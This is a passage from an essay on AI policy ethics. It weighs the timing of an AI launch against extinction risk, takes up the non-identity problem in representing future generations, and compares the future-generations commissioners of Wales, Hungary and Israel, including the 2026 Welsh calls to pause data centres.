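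Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. Bostrom expects this research to go fastest just after developers have a working system to study. In many versions of the model, it is therefore best to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, a policy that responds to their results does better than any launch date fixed in advance.

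The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its death rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but the actual number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die soon. If the formula uses the real death rate and research still reduces the risk by 10% a year, launching at once is best only when the risk is below about 6%, rather than about 19%. At a 20% risk, living people would do better to wait several years than eight months.

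Living people's interests also differ. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer system that her grandfather will not live to see, so her interests on this question may be closer to those of the unborn than to his.

People who agree that survival matters can disagree about how dangerous AI is. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

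Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter, and he doesn't derive a particular policy from the model. In 2003 he showed that when all possible future people count, even very long delays can be the best choice if they reduce existential risk. Binder (2021) similarly found, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational even for humanity as a whole, but that people who cared about their own survival should accept larger risks.

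### Two thresholds

As an invented example, suppose a rule delays advanced AI by a year, and 30 million people die whom the AI would have saved, about half of all deaths in a year. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by *d*, the expected number of living people it saves is 8 billion × *d*. Counting only living people, the delay saves more lives than it loses if *d* is more than 30 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.375 percentage points. If *d* is smaller than that, the case for the rule depends on the appeal to future people.

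The calculation can also include 80 billion people who will be born later if humanity survives. A year's delay does them almost no harm, while extinction would prevent them from ever living. The threshold then becomes 30 million divided by 88 billion, or about 0.034 percentage points.

| Cut in extinction risk | Living people saved on average | Future people saved on average | Deaths from the delay | Does the delay pay? |
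|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5 points | 40 million | 400 million | 30 million | Yes, for the living alone |
| 0.1 points | 8 million | 80 million | 30 million | Only if future people count |
| 0.02 points | 1.6 million | 16 million | 30 million | No |

The appeal to future people changes the answer only for rules between the two thresholds, which are also the rules a present majority might reasonably object to. Among people alive today, a delay that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points causes 22 million more deaths than it prevents. Most of those who die because of the delay would be old or ill people who could have voted against the rule.

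Both thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the AI would have prevented all 62 million deaths in the year, the threshold for the living would rise to about 0.78 points. If it would have given the 30 million only ten more years each, while extinction would take 40 years from everyone, counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the threshold for the living to about 0.09 points.

The lower threshold falls much further if there will be more future people. With 10<sup>14</sup>, the estimate Barrett and Schmidt cite, the delay would be justified if it reduced the risk by about one in 3 million. The same reasoning would justify each further year of delay as long as that year's research removed as much risk, however many living people died in the meantime. This is another form of Shulman and Thornley's worry about extreme demands.

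The appeal to future generations matters most to people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. If the risk is 10% and a year's delay for research lowers it to 9.6%, the benefit to living people is enough to justify the delay. At a 1% risk, the same proportional reduction is only 0.04 percentage points, which justifies the delay only if future people count too. Someone who takes Ord's 10% estimate seriously may therefore seldom need to appeal to future generations.

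### The dispute over rules between the thresholds

Supporters of representation can say that future people need it for these rules, because a group without votes needs protection only when the majority would gain at its expense. On this view, people who want longer lives have no right to gamble with everyone who might come after them.

Someone who thinks the interests of living people are enough can answer that a majority understands its own interests when it refuses to lose 30 million people to save 8 million. Under the two-thirds threshold, 140 members could make sick voters bear a sacrifice that the other 160 had refused on their behalf. Shulman and Thornley also fear that if longtermists seem ready to impose such burdens, the public will reject their whole programme, including the parts that would benefit everyone.

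Living people may care about the future even if no one represents future generations. Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong to Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, arguing that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that years of life do not measure these desires. If living people gave each future person a tenth of the weight they give one another, the threshold in the example would fall from 0.375 to about 0.19 points. A vote among the living could then justify some of the disputed rules.

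Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also doubted that voters give much weight to the distant future, since governments spend far more on services for current citizens than on nuclear waste or climate change, and leave large debts behind. Spending is reasonable evidence that voters give the distant future little weight, but it doesn't show that they would accept extinction in return for longer lives.

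Counting deaths may also understate living people's case against a reckless launch. Kulveit pointed out that a real patient decides whether to have an operation, while Bostrom's analysis leaves the decision to a social planner. A man might accept a 20% risk of death for himself but refuse to let a surgeon impose it on his daughter. A company that launches a dangerous system imposes the risk on 8 billion people, most of whom have not agreed to it. Many people also think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone from disease. If they are right, the rights of the living could justify a rule even when it leads to more deaths than it prevents.

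Another critic in the same discussion observed that AI might leave people alive in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. This matters most for lock-in, because if medicine let people live for 1,400 years, those alive today would spend centuries under a regime they could not remove. The prospect of such a long life makes an early launch attractive, but it would also give them a selfish reason to fear lock-in.

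A rule that clearly benefits the living does not need entrenchment if voters will keep it anyway. Shulman and Thornley give some reasons why they might not. People find a global catastrophe hard to imagine, and anyone who campaigns for safety carries much of the burden but gets only a tiny share of the benefit. An entrenched rule could guard against these failures, but the living would then be binding themselves in advance on their own behalf.

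Bostrom also warns that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban if officials keep putting off the launch, and those officials may always be people healthy enough to wait. Enforcing the ban could also require a powerful system of control and push the world towards totalitarianism, which is one of the outcomes the rule is supposed to prevent. For the living, a rule that ends when a system passes agreed tests is safer than one that ends only when 200 members lose their fear of a launch.

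All the disputed rules depend on counting the 80 billion people whom extinction would prevent from existing. Anyone who thinks people aren't harmed by never being born will set the threshold back to 0.375.

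## Whether people who may never exist can be represented

The 80 billion later people in that example do not exist now, and if humanity dies out they never will. A lawyer can represent a client who is absent, asleep or in a coma, but the client must exist. Philosophers have several reasons to doubt that future people can be represented, and these reasons count much more heavily against some AI rules than against others.

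### People who do not exist yet

The simplest doubt is that people who don't exist have no interests or rights to represent. González-Ricoy, on the Blog of the APA, does not find this very worrying, because although future people have no rights today, they will have them once they are born, and that is enough to give us duties now. Suppose an engineer programs an AI system to cut off a city's water in 2130. None of the people who will go thirsty is alive yet, but they will have a right to water when it is cut off, and the engineer has already arranged to violate that right.

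Political representation may require more than a future right. In *Representing the Future*, Santos Campos (2020) argues that nobody can politically represent future people, although lawmakers can still consider their interests. On this view, a parliament that keeps a licensing law for the sake of people in 2130 considers their interests but does not represent them. The law protects the same people either way, so the distinction matters mainly for officials who claim power in future people's name.

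González-Ricoy's answer works only for people who will be born. *What We Owe to Future People* (Finneron-Burns 2015) separates future people who will certainly exist from merely possible people, whose existence depends on our choices. The engineer's victims can belong to the first group, because the city will have the same residents in 2130 whether or not he tampers with the water. Large political decisions rarely leave the future population unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people alive now can affect whether future people exist, how many there are and who they are.

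### The non-identity problem

Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm. The philosopher Derek Parfit inferred that if your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, a different child would have been born instead of you. Political decisions change whom people meet and when they have children. Parfit imagined a choice between two economic policies, one of which would make the standard of living slightly higher over the next century. He thought that after three centuries, nobody in the community would also have been born under the other policy.

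Suppose a parliament repeals its AI licensing law in 2040, and by 2060 a regime that controls the most powerful AI systems has made itself impossible to remove. Maria is born under this regime in 2095. She has enough to eat and enjoys her life, but she will never be able to vote or read what she likes. If parliament had kept the law, her grandparents would have had different jobs in different cities and would probably never have met. The repeal has therefore probably not made Maria worse off, and a commissioner who had blocked it on her behalf would probably have prevented her from being born.

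This threatens the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should take part in it. The political theorist Clare Heyward asked in a 2008 article whether the principle can include future people. Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, had already answered that it cannot include remote ones. If our decisions affect people who cannot take part, the principle demands the impossible. Tännsjö saves it by denying that we affect remote generations. In the ordinary sense, a decision affects Maria only if her life would have gone differently without it, and without this one she would never have existed. If he is right, a supporter of entrenched AI rules cannot use the principle on her behalf.

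Children already conceived when parliament voted are an exception, because they would have been born either way, and they would be about 20 when the regime took over. Tännsjö also accepts that someone who hides a can of poisoned food harms the person who eats it generations later, presumably because a hidden can does not change who is born. A hidden fault in an AI system could work in the same way. If two versions of a system behaved identically until 2100, when the faulty one seized control, the same people would be alive in 2100 with either version. A company that knowingly released the faulty one would therefore harm them in the plainest sense. Parliament's choice of whether to have a licensing law, however, does change who is born, so later people would have a clearer complaint against the company than against the parliament that failed to regulate it.

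According to González-Ricoy, most philosophers probably think the non-identity problem can be overcome. One way is to give rights to future people as a class. Whoever is alive in 2095 will have a right to self-government, and an official can defend that right without knowing who they will be, much as a member of parliament represents whoever lives in her district. In another version of this argument, all later generations will share an interest in our storing nuclear waste safely. Tännsjö calls this fallacious because each later person whose life is worth living must be glad that we stored the waste as we did, since otherwise she would not exist. He doubts that people can share an interest that none of them has individually.

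"Must be glad" is too strong. A man whose parents met in a refugee camp can enjoy being alive and still condemn the war that drove them there. Maria can likewise want a free press in 2095 without wishing her grandparents had never met. But Tännsjö is right that the class reply doesn't show how the repeal made any particular person worse off.

Another reply compares Maria's life with a minimum that everyone should have, rather than with the life she would otherwise have had, and counts it as harm to cause someone to exist below that minimum. If the minimum is the capacity for collective decision that voters had in 2040, as Thompson's trusteeship suggests, Maria can see that she has less, whoever her grandparents were. But agreeing on the minimum is hard. The regime might keep its subjects healthy and rich, and someone who measures harm only by welfare would then find nothing wrong with Maria's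 life.

A third reply is that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for nobody in particular. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, holds that a person's wellbeing matters on condition that she exists, but that it doesn't matter who she is. He illustrates this with two groups of people at different levels of wellbeing. The table adds names, a safety rule and a third row for extinction to his example.

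| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No safety rule | 5 | 3 | never exists |
| Safety rule | 5 | never exists | 5 |
| Extinction | never exists | never exists | never exists |

Frick can say that the second row is better than the first because the people who exist in it do better, even though Ana gains nothing and Carla has no worse life to compare hers with. This is a good reason for the rule, but an odd one for a representative to give. She would be judging which world is better, as any citizen may, rather than passing on a complaint from Ben, whom the rule prevents from existing. Frick's condition also gives her nothing to say about the third row, where no one does badly because no one exists.

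### When nobody is left to complain

Finneron-Burns examines extinction using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it cannot be justified to everyone on principles they could not reasonably reject. She thinks the theory avoids the non-identity problem, and that we owe people who will exist the same justification we owe the living. She then considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would stop billions of happy people from being born, it would end civilisation and the only intelligent life we know of, it could kill people painfully or early, and it could cause despair among those who saw it coming or had been prevented from having children.

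She accepts only the last two. A person who is never born bears no burden and has no standpoint from which to reject anything, and Scanlon's theory does not allow people to reject a principle merely because it would make the world worse. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and this hurt nobody, the resulting extinction would not be wrong. Secretly sterilising everyone would be wrong even if it were painless, because it would treat them with disrespect.

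On this account, extinction is wrong because of what it does to the people alive when it happens, some of whom may not have been born yet. If the repeal of 2040 led to extinction in 2042, nearly everyone who died would have been alive when parliament voted. If extinction came in 2130, nearly all the victims would have been born after the vote, and a representative could object on their behalf to the killing, provided that one of the answers to the non-identity problem succeeds. She could not object on behalf of the people who would otherwise have lived after 2130, because they would never exist. They include almost all of the 10<sup>14</sup> people in the estimate that Barrett and Schmidt cite.

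Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think that contractualists can take account of people who may never exist. They draw on a late article by Parfit, who argued that existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. If humanity survives, later people will exist, live well and be glad of it. Beard and Kaczmarek say that when we choose extinction, we ignore the interests those people have in the outcome where they exist, and so fail to benefit them, although we do not leave them worse off.

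Every couple who decide not to have another child also fail to benefit someone in this way. Finneron-Burns and others argue that if possible people could object to this, we would be acting wrongly almost all the time. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that a claim to be brought into existence can be much weaker than a living person's claim to be helped. That is sensible, but it weakens any case for AI rules that relies on the claims of possible people. In the earlier example, a year's delay leads to 30 million deaths and there are 80 billion possible people. If each of them counts for one hundredth of a living person, the delay must cut the risk of extinction by about 0.34 percentage points to be justified, hardly less than the 0.375 needed if they count for nothing. Beard and Kaczmarek also allow that a contractualist may legitimately deny possible people any claim. A law that lets 140 members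 of parliament defeat 160 should have a less disputed basis.

Lock-in does not raise this difficulty, because Maria will exist and live under the regime. The same is true of a permanent loss of control in which machines rule over people who are still alive. Finneron-Burns's *'Humanity'* describes a possible future called "Hell on Earth", in which everybody leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. Those people would have many grounds for complaint. If their lives were so bad that it would have been better never to be born, most philosophers would also think that whoever caused those lives could no longer use the non-identity problem as a defence. Tännsjö disagrees even in this case, since preventing these people's lives would not have made their lives better. But few people share his view that creating miserable lives does not affect those who live them.

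A representative who counted only complaints would prefer extinction to a harsh lock-in, and many people might accept that preference. But she would also have some reason to prefer extinction to an ordinary future, because some people in any large population have terrible lives and could complain about them, while people who were never born could not complain about missing good ones. Beard and Kaczmarek raise a similar problem for theories that count only the bad lives we add to the world. Few supporters of an office for future generations would want its holder to reason this way, so supporters need another account of why humanity should continue.

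### What is bad about extinction, if not the missing people

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler first considers how the prospect of human extinction would affect the living. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes his use of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no child has been born for 25 years. Nobody in the novel need die early, but people know they are the last. Scheffler thinks we would then find it hard to care about much that we care about now. Someone trying to cure cancer, for example, expects a cure to benefit other people after she dies. This account is persuasive for a slow extinction, but people might not have time to despair in a sudden AI catastrophe.

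Scheffler also thinks humanity is valuable in itself, and Frick bases his positive argument on this. He compares humanity with natural wonders, works of art and cultures, which people value for their own sake. A person who values something this way wants it to survive but need not want more of it. We can therefore have a reason to keep humanity going without a reason to create as many people as possible. A law against extinction would then resemble a law protecting an ancient temple, which a parliament can pass without claiming to represent the temple or its future visitors.

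Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than a monument, because its members die and must be replaced. Anyone who argues that we should preserve humanity must therefore give some reason to create people, and say roughly how many are enough. Frick finds humanity's special value in capacities such as language, reason, moral sensitivity and art, but Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity simply *is* those capacities, it could continue without any human beings. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because a rule based on Frick's view might permit machines to replace us if they composed music and cared about right and wrong. Many supporters of AI safety rules would consider that the very catastrophe the rules are meant to prevent.

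Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that humanity's existence has no value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He imagines an endless future in which every life is barely worth living, and another in which every life falls just short of that. He expects most people to think the first better than extinction and the second worse. He then moves from one to the other by changing a single life at a time. If humanity's existence has extra value, survival should be better than extinction in some of these mixtures even though the bad lives outweigh the good ones. Fanciullo thinks his opponents must accept this or rule it out arbitrarily, so he bases the case against extinction on future welfare alone. But some people would willingly accept it, since a slightly unhappy civilisation may still be worth continuing. Fanciullo must also give up the idea that extinction has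 victims, unless a good life that nobody lives is a loss to someone.

In a later article that Fanciullo discusses, Kaczmarek and Beard suggest that extinction would wrong the dead, because earlier people made great sacrifices for posterity that will have been worthwhile only if posterity exists and lives well. This gives real people a complaint, but they are past people, so a representative of future generations would be the wrong official to bring it. Anyone who agrees with Gosseries that we cannot significantly affect the dead will reject the complaint altogether.

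The claim that entrenched rules represent later people is therefore more convincing for rules against lock-in or loss of control than for rules against extinction. Supporters of rules against lock-in or loss of control need an answer to the non-identity problem, and the best available is probably a minimum standard of self-government. A rule against extinction can protect future people from being killed, but the wish for more people to come after them needs another justification, such as the value of humanity or of happy lives. Living citizens can act on that value but can also disagree about it.

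Many AI rules would make both extinction and permanent machine rule less likely, so their supporters need not choose between the two arguments. One example is a requirement that people can always shut down a powerful system. A ban on AI systems that help people design pandemic viruses, however, mainly prevents deaths. Its supporters have a simple case based on the people a virus would kill, and claiming to represent people who might never be born would only make that case more doubtful.

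Tännsjö would treat such decisions as questions with right and wrong answers, not as conflicts of interest to be settled by counting those affected. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a larger group's majority is more likely to be right, under conditions that include voters being on average more likely to be right than wrong. This view does not by itself favour a two-thirds threshold, because such a threshold protects bad laws as well as good ones.

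### What remote people will want

Thompson's worry that we know little about what later people will want applies even when they are certain to exist. González-Ricoy adds that their priorities will differ, both between generations and within each one. A lawmaker in 1840 who tried to guess the wishes of people in 2040 would have known nothing of antibiotics or computers. Advanced AI could make the next two centuries even harder to imagine.

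The usual answer is to protect only the interests that nearly all later people will share, in staying alive and in controlling the machines that govern them. Only people who will exist have an interest in staying alive, which is different from an interest in being born. People have an interest in control whatever they think of their government, because they lose little by having the power to remove a regime they love but may lose nearly everything if they can't remove one they hate. A representative therefore does not need to know what the people of 2095 will think of their government.

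Lock-in makes the objection harder to answer, because a regime could influence what its subjects want. If it controlled the schools and people's everyday AI systems, Maria might grow up believing that elections were a primitive custom. A representative who tried to predict her wishes would correctly predict that she was content. Supporters of a rule against lock-in must therefore say that Maria has an interest in self-government whether or not she wants it. That is plausible, since people's approval of a regime is poor evidence that it serves them well if the regime manufactured that approval. But this reasoning lets the representative disregard what future people will actually think, and since they can't contradict her, she should argue this way for very few interests.

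## What offices for future generations have done in Wales, Hungary and Israel

Israel, Hungary and Wales have each appointed an official to speak for people not yet born. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its commissioner in 2001, the Hungarian parliament elected one in 2008, and the Welsh commissioner started work in 2016. Their careers are the best available evidence of which interests such officials choose to defend and how governments treat them when they obstruct policy. Most of their work concerned pensions, pollution, health and transport, so any lesson for AI safety rules has to be inferred.

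### Wales: recommendations that need an answer

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act became law in April 2015. It requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 bodies that must comply with it, from the Welsh ministers and local councils to health boards, national parks and the Arts Council. Each must publish objectives, explain how it will fund them, and report its progress every year.

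Ministers appoint the commissioner for seven years after consulting a committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker took over in March 2023. Seven years is longer than a Senedd term, so a commissioner normally works under more than one government. But the commissioner criticises the same ministers who choose the next commissioner and fund the office, which had about £1.5 million a year in its early years. Senedd members question the commissioner annually, in hearings like the one transcribed in the Senedd's *Y Pwyllgor Cydraddoldeb a Chyfiawnder Cymdeithasol*.

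The commissioner can give advice, do research, review how public bodies apply the Act and make recommendations. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation, and Rose notes that they must justify any departure. The commissioner cannot cancel a decision or delay a bill. Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026) describes a formal review as the commissioner's strongest power. Walker announced one of energy policy in July 2026. If Welsh ministers wanted to repeal an AI licensing law, the commissioner could make them give their reasons. However, the Act does not bind the Senedd, so its members could still vote for the repeal.

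The best-known decision that supporters credit to the Act came in 2019, when the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport that Howe had opposed. Drakeford cited both the cost and the environmental damage, and it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered. In *Future generations don't have a vote*, the office of the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales credits Walker with challenging the Welsh Government to stop coal mining for good and with widening its work on river pollution. The Act has occasionally helped people outside government too. Wales247 reported that a seaweed farm used it to appeal successfully against a short-term licence.

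Walker's verdict on the Act's first ten years was mixed. The commissioner has to publish a progress report every five years, a year before a Senedd election. When the 2025 report came out, he was "frustrated at progress", according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. He found strong support for the Act across the public sector, but many of the local boards that bring public bodies together were working badly. He had asked every public body to plan how it would offer the voluntary Real Living Wage, and only 13 of 56 already offered it. The health service had cut spending on prevention while it struggled with preventable disease, which he called "an act of collective self-sabotage".

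Audit Wales, which checks public spending, published a separate study on the same day. It found that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Auditors saw good examples, but they also found public bodies that had barely considered the Act explicitly, or hadn't done so at all, particularly in the health system. This is a serious criticism, because the Act mainly requires officials to consider the needs of future generations. However, the audit cannot show how Welsh public bodies would have behaved without the Act, and they might have planned even less for the long term.

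The Welsh Government has a duty to answer but can choose how much to say, and its first answer to both reports was polite and brief. A spokesperson told the BBC that the Act had changed how the government worked, that ministers remained committed to it, and that they would study the recommendations before replying formally. When a journalist from Nation.Cymru asked for the government's opinion on Walker's dismissal of economic growth as a 20th-century strategy, a spokesperson said an official response would come in due course.

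Much of what Walker asks for would help people who are already alive. A voter could support his positions on child poverty, diabetes and arts funding without considering future generations. Flooding is closer to the classic case for such an office, because the number of Welsh homes at risk, now 273,000, could double within a century.

The foreword to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks the present generation for clean air and for taking difficult decisions. Walker, the commissioner, writes that he made each of his recommendations with her in mind. She is a vivid way to explain the job, but his office chose her views, and a commissioner who wanted cheaper energy and faster growth could invent a child who was grateful for those.

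### The call to pause data centres

AI has been on Walker's agenda since he took office. His strategy for 2023 to 2030, as summarised in Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), lists better healthcare, transport and education as possible benefits of AI, and human rights, fairness and a shortage of digital skills as concerns. Almost one in five people in Wales lacked basic digital skills. The 2025–26 annual report lists AI and food as the two areas of "critical focus".

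By 2026 the argument in Wales was mostly about where to put data centres. Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* reports that they cluster in the north and between Bridgend and Newport in the south, and that the UK Government expects £10 billion of investment. A longer Senedd Research briefing, also titled *Data centres in Wales* (2026), covers their demands on electricity, water and land, their effects on wildlife, and the planning system. In October, Friends of the Earth's *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales* asked people to petition for a moratorium until the Welsh Government had a clear plan. It complained that some councils had approved data centres without fully considering the effects on people, wildlife and the climate.

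Ministers then took over the decision on one very large project in the east of Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to consider it (Shipton, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, 12 November 2026). Opponents celebrated, but calling in an application only moves the decision to ministers, who may still approve it.

Later that month Walker went much further, calling on the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres anywhere in Wales until national guidance and safeguards were in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). He also wanted decisions about them to comply with the 2015 Act. The Welsh countryside charity CPRW supported him and wanted approvals to stop until someone had assessed the environmental impact of all the data centres together (Shipton, 2026,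 *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). That is sensible, since a council that considers one application at a time may never add up the demand for water or power.

Walker asked for guidance on approving buildings and his allies gave environmental reasons, so the dispute was about planning and the environment, not extinction, lock-in or loss of control. A Welsh pause would do little about those dangers, because a company that could not build in Cardiff could train the same system in Texas. The Senedd controls planning but not product safety or telecommunications, so a law to license dangerous AI systems would probably have to come from Westminster. Walker's call shows that an office for future generations will ask a government to pause an AI project, but it is weak evidence that such an office would notice or understand the dangers that an entrenched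 AI safety rule is meant to prevent.

By 4 December, ministers had not agreed to the pause he wanted, and the charity was still calling for one. Their predecessors had been cautious. In January 2026, the minister for energy and planning said in an answer published by the Senedd (*WQ98006*, 2026) that a new advisory group would help the government understand AI's environmental effects, and that officials were discussing cooling technology with data centre operators. In September, the Labour politician Andy Burnham rejected a call for a moratorium from one of his own party's MPs and said that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*).

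Ministers would not have to stop even if Walker formally recommended it. They could refuse and explain that Wales needs the jobs. This may be the right arrangement for data centres, since a later government can close one or make it use less water. The case for giving an official more power is stronger when a mistake would be permanent.

### Hungary: strong powers and a new constitution

Hungary's commissioner had much stronger powers over a narrower subject. In 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, for a six-year term. His main job was to protect the constitutional right to a healthy environment for both present and future people.

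According to Rose's data, the office had an unusually long list of powers. Citizens could send Fülöp petitions, and he could investigate private companies as well as public bodies. He could read business secrets if he kept them confidential. He could challenge regulations in court and refer any law within his field to the Constitutional Court. He could also suspend an official decision that directly endangered the environment, and he helped prepare Hungary's position on environmental questions in the European Union. An official guarding against AI catastrophe would particularly need the right to see business secrets, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about their systems' dangers.

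Fülöp investigated and criticised a plan for a straw-burning power station at Szerencs, near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage site. The plant was never built, but local winemakers had also opposed it, so he can take only part of the credit. As Smith reported, Fülöp never used his power to suspend decisions.

In 2010 an alliance led by the Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to adopt a new constitution without the opposition. From 1 January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the four parliamentary commissioners, and one of the new commissioner's two deputies became responsible for future generations. Fülöp moved into that deputy's post and resigned later that year, although his original term would have run until 2014.

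The deputy can still give advice, make recommendations, monitor policy and propose laws. But he has to go through the commissioner to reach the government, and he can no longer investigate or go to court on his own. Rose considers the change so fundamental that he counts the deputy as a new institution.

Legal protection did not prevent any of this. On Rose's scale, the old office and the new one both have the strongest legal basis, a link to the constitution. The constitution still mentioned "future generations" after the office had lost most of its powers. This suggests that protecting an AI regulator's name in an entrenched rule achieves little unless the same clause protects its right to inspect companies and take them to court.

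Even a well-drafted clause would not have stopped a party with two-thirds of the seats. In the earlier example, 200 of 300 members could repeal the AI licensing law, and defenders of the threshold hoped that so large a majority would reflect wide agreement. But Hungary's electoral system turned a little over half of the votes into more than two-thirds of the seats. Under such a system, a two-thirds requirement may not protect a law from a single party that wins a little over half of the votes.

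The entrenchment now protects the weaker office. Hungary elected another government in 2026, and it would need two-thirds of parliament, rather than an ordinary majority, to restore an independent commissioner in the constitution. This is a small example of the dead-hand problem, in which the rule that binds later voters reduces protection for future generations.

### Israel: a veto that nobody wrote down

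The Knesset gave its commissioner a wider remit than Hungary's commissioner had. The law listed 12 areas where large effects on future generations were expected, including the environment, health, education, the economy, justice, and science and technology. An official Knesset document gave genetic engineering and "the consequences of a technological development" as examples of what the commissioner should examine. Of the three offices, Israel's therefore had the clearest basis for studying a technology like AI.

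Candidates for the post needed a degree in a relevant subject and five years' work in it, and could not have been politically active in the previous two years. A public committee examined them and nominated at least two, each backed by four or more of its members. The speaker of the Knesset then appointed one of them with the agreement of a Knesset committee. These rules were a serious attempt to keep party politicians out of the job, although politicians still made the final choice. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, took up the post in 2001 for a five-year term.

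Shoham received most draft laws and could demand information from government agencies. Knesset committees also had to invite him to meetings on any bill he thought would affect future generations. The law set no deadline for his comments. In Rose's view, this gave him a suspensive veto in practice, because he could delay a bill by saying he was not ready. No office that Rose examined had a formal veto over legislation.

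The delay had no time limit, which made it potentially stronger than the two-year postponement in Ekeli's scheme. A fixed limit would have made the power easier to defend, because members of parliament could have seen how much power they were giving up. An unlimited delay to a new AI safety law could have worked as a full veto.

Shoham began with the pension system. He also used "backcasting", in which planners describe a desirable future and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. His later projects dealt with drinking water, air quality, preventive healthcare and the coastline, and he also hoped to reduce hatred and division in Israeli society. According to Rose's data, he initiated 166 bills, of which 93 (56%) became law. That would be an impressive record for any member of a parliament, but the count doesn't show how much each bill changed or how many would have passed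 without him.

When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The law creating the office stayed in force until 2010, so the post was vacant for about four years. Rose attributes the end of the office to political quarrels and a change of government. He also cites a thesis by Aharon Ariel Lavi to support the view that such strong powers can lack legitimacy and acceptance. Members of the Knesset may well have disliked waiting for an unelected official, and some religious politicians had already accused Shoham of promoting a secular agenda.

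France had ended a similar body in much the same way. It created a Council for the Rights of Future Generations in 1993, led by the undersea explorer Jacques Cousteau, who resigned in 1995 in protest at French nuclear tests. The government did not fill the vacant seats, but the decree that set up the council stayed in force until 2003.

An entrenched law can fail in the same way, because a supermajority requirement for repeal doesn't force anyone to make an appointment. If an AI licensing law allows a company to release a powerful system unless a commissioner objects, a government that wants to weaken the law only has to leave the post empty. If the law instead forbids release without the commissioner's approval, an empty post stops every release, including releases of safe and useful systems, and the companies will press the government to fill it. The second rule protects better against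 neglect, but it also lets a hostile government turn the licensing law into a ban. Drafters could avoid both results by keeping the old commissioner in office until a new one arrives, or by letting a court make the appointment after six months.

### The three offices among 25

Rose looked for similar bodies in every country that the research organisation Freedom House rated as free. To qualify, a body had to have regular access to parliament or government across several areas of policy, and its documents had to give future people's interests at least as much weight as anyone else's. He found 25 bodies in 17 countries, mostly in Europe, and 16 of the bodies still existed in 2022. Many of their names refer to sustainable development instead of future generations.

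He sorts them by how they choose their members. Nine were independent guardians, like the three commissioners, and their members are usually chosen for their expertise. Six were committees of politicians or civil servants. Since 1993, for example, Finland's Committee for the Future, which consists of members of parliament, has discussed the country's prospects over the next 20 to 50 years. The other ten were councils on which different interests have seats. Belgium's has 24 voting members from employers' associations, trade unions, environmental and development groups, and youth organisations.

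The guardians have been the most fragile. Five of the nine had ended by 2022, compared with two of the six internal committees and two of the ten councils. Rose suggests that ties to many parts of society may have made the councils more stable. For example, a Belgian government that wanted to abolish its council would antagonize employers as well as environmentalists. Walker also seems to see value in an internal committee, since he has called on the Senedd to set up one like Finland's Committee for the Future alongside his own office.

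A council on AI could copy the Belgian model by giving seats to AI companies, unions and safety researchers. It would probably be hard to abolish, but it might struggle to issue warnings because the companies would vote on its statements.

To compare the bodies' powers, Rose gives each a score out of 21. A body earns up to nine points for different instruments, such as giving advice or going to court, and a tenth if any of them can force the government to respond. It earns up to five for the stages of policymaking it can reach, three for the branches of government, and three for the strength of its legal basis. Rose's data give these results:

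| Office | Instruments (of 10) | Stages (of 5) | Branches (of 3) | Legal basis (of 3) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hungarian commissioner, 2008–2011 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Israeli commissioner, 2001–2006 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Hungarian deputy, since 2012 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Welsh commissioner, since 2016 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

The average for all 25 is 9.4, so even the Welsh commissioner, who can only ask for reasons, is stronger than most.

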